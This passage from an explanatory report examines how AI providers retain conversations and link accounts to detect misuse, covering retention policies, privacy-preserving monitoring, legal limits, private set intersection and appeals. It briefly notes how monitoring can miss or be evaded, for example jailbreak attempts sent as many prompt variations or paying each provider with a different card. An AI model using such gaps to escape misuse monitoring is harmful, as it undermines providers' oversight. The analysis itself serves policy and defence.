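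The guarantee therefore makes small campaigns undetectable by design. With seven accounts, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules out detection, but noise and the removal of rare keywords may still hide the campaign.

The loss seems modest for studies of general trends. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a non-private system, and that an attack designed to identify whose data Urania had used revealed little. But people may like general summaries because they omit the unusual details an investigator needs. *SHIP* (2026) adds that most existing methods of this kind release each attribute separately. Separate counts of people who asked for login pages and people who asked about hosting don't show whether anyone did both.

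### What providers kept in late 2026

The providers' own terms give these periods:

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years and scores up to 7; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Claude's most capable models, for organisations | At least 30 days by default | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
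| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Not stored | Images that may show child sexual abuse |
| Gemini for consumers | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with history off | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that users can't delete reviewed chats because Google has disconnected them from the account. This protects the user's identity but makes the chats useless for linking. With history off, Google keeps chats for only 72 hours, which is too short to connect sessions a week apart, though it reserves the right to keep some data longer to prevent abuse.

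Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, to be stored for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons. People trying to jailbreak a model may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and campaigns such as state espionage show up only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers gets access only in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation.

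Anthropic predicted in its risk report that customers would dislike the policy and that it might lose business if competitors didn't follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, which uses software to look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the text. The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

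Anthropic has since taken a similar step. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began phasing in that autumn, let business customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the system is ready for them. Anthropic may withdraw this option from customers who misuse it.

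Anthropic's software sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. The customer now has to provide staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This should work well when a thief uses a company's stolen API key, because the company wants to stop the thief and knows what its own employees do, but it works badly when the customer is the offender. A campaign spread over three customers would also leave its records in three separate stores, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare them.

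Both companies allow exceptions to their strictest promise, zero retention. OpenAI may withdraw it from a particular customer for certain models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It can then store flagged content and have staff read it. This targeted approach seems better than keeping everyone's text, but OpenAI can't recover what the customer sent before the investigation began.

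### Legal limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary for that purpose. Preventing abuse can be such a purpose. Google, for example, cites its "legitimate interests" and those of its users and the public as its legal basis for processing Gemini chats to detect fraud and security risks. A provider that kept records to detect misuse would need a separate justification to later use them to choose advertisements.

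EU law gives extra protection to information about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover data from which someone could infer such facts, so a linked history of innocent questions may qualify even if no question mentions an illness.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a tool that one's business depends on might be serious enough to count, though losing a free chatbot account may not be. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if others rely on it heavily. The rule could therefore still apply to a provider whose reviewers nearly always approve the monitor's recommendations.

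The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly governs disclosure. A covered company can't voluntarily hand over the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies, such as consent, protecting the company's own rights or property, or an emergency that threatens someone's life. The company may generally give other records, such as a customer's network address, to anyone except the government. Companies can therefore share linking keys with each other more easily than they can share prompts. Congress wrote the law with email and remote storage in mind, and how far it covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled.

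### Projects spread over several providers

To detect a project spread over several providers, the companies would have to share information, because keeping their own logs for longer doesn't help. They already share some. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps a company recognise a method of misuse, but it doesn't provide a shared list of suspicious customers.

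OpenAI (2025) lists the Forum and the Tech Coalition, an alliance against child sexual abuse online, among its partners. The Coalition's Lantern programme comes closer to what linking would need. Its members share details such as usernames and email addresses of accounts that broke their child-safety rules, and each recipient has to investigate before it acts. Companies also warn each other directly about people one of them has already caught, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the repeat offender behind the Kenyan political posts.

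Two companies could find common suspects by swapping their lists, but each would then learn about all of the other's suspects. Hashing the entries first (using a fixed function to turn each one into a code) doesn't protect them enough. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, so a company could hash them all and match the results against the other's list.

Private set intersection solves this problem. One version works as follows:

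1. Both companies turn each entry, such as a payment card number, into a number by the same public method.
2. Each company raises its own numbers to a secret power, keeps only the remainder after division by an agreed prime, and sends the results to the other.
3. Each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power and again keeps the remainder.
4. The companies compare the results. Entries that were the same at the start are still the same, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter.

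In a small example with the prime 23, each company raises numbers to the power of its secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The first company's secret is 5, the second's is 7, and a card they share becomes the number 3. The first company computes 3⁵ and sends the remainder, 13. The second then computes 13⁷, which leaves 9. In the other direction, the second company computes 3⁷ and sends the remainder, 2. The first then computes 2⁵, which also leaves 9, so the card matches. A different card that becomes 4 would end up as 16. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can work backwards to the other's entries.

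The mathematics works, but the companies still have to decide whom to put on the lists. If they include only banned accounts, the phisher's cards won't appear, because nothing the phisher did looked suspicious. If they include every customer, they will learn which people use both services, and almost all of those people are innocent. A variant could reveal a match only if the two companies' risk scores together pass a threshold. This would limit what the companies learn, but they would still compare just as many people. All versions need an exact match, so a phisher who pays each company with a different card would go undetected.

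A company can also cheat by adding guesses to its list, for instance to find out which of its own customers have gone to a competitor. Competition law may limit how far rivals can coordinate on which customers to refuse. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because a person whom one company has wrongly banned cannot go elsewhere if every other company copies the ban.

In 2021 Apple announced a system that would use a form of private set intersection to check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until about 30 photos matched. The cryptography limited what Apple would see, but it did not determine who would control the list. Critics objected that governments could demand the addition of other images, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

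Matching accounts across AI providers is easier to defend if it is narrow. Providers could compare only accounts already under investigation for serious harm, require each company to confirm a match from its own evidence, and delete everything that doesn't match. This would help with known actors who move between services, but would do little about an actor's first campaign if it consisted entirely of ordinary requests.

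### Notice, appeal and outside audit

If a provider wrongly links someone to a criminal, that person can object only after learning about the link. Immediate notice might warn a real criminal, so the provider may have good reason to delay notice during an investigation, but this doesn't justify withholding it indefinitely after closing an account.

Several systems, including Microsoft's, now notify business customers of suspected abuse. Under OpenAI's new system, customers receive the full alert and can appeal by choosing to share the relevant text. This protects privacy by default, but a customer may have to give up some privacy to prove innocence.

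Consumers generally have less information. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and publishes how many do and how many succeed. A low success rate could mean the bans were right, or that people couldn't answer an accusation nobody had explained to them. Many also won't bother to appeal the loss of a free account they can replace in minutes.

Explaining a link to a user is difficult because the evidence may concern someone else. A parent who is told that their card also paid for a banned account could learn what their teenager has been doing. A provider could instead name the kind of evidence, such as a shared payment method, and invite the user to explain it. A different employee should then decide the appeal, with access to the original conversations if they still exist.

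Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a conversation stored under its 30-day policy, and reviewers can't alter the log. Eligible organisations can get audit logs of access to their data. This discourages snooping, but a log of who opened a conversation doesn't show whether they had a good reason to. Ordinary security audits check whether a company follows its access rules, not whether it has linked accounts correctly.

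No major AI provider appears to have published an outside audit of those links. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for requiring one, since it makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor of an AI provider could check how many accounts in a random sample of linked accounts belonged together, then count how many innocent people's histories staff opened for each confirmed campaign. The auditor could also open pairs of unrelated test accounts that share a card or a network address, use them only for ordinary work, and see how many the provider closes.
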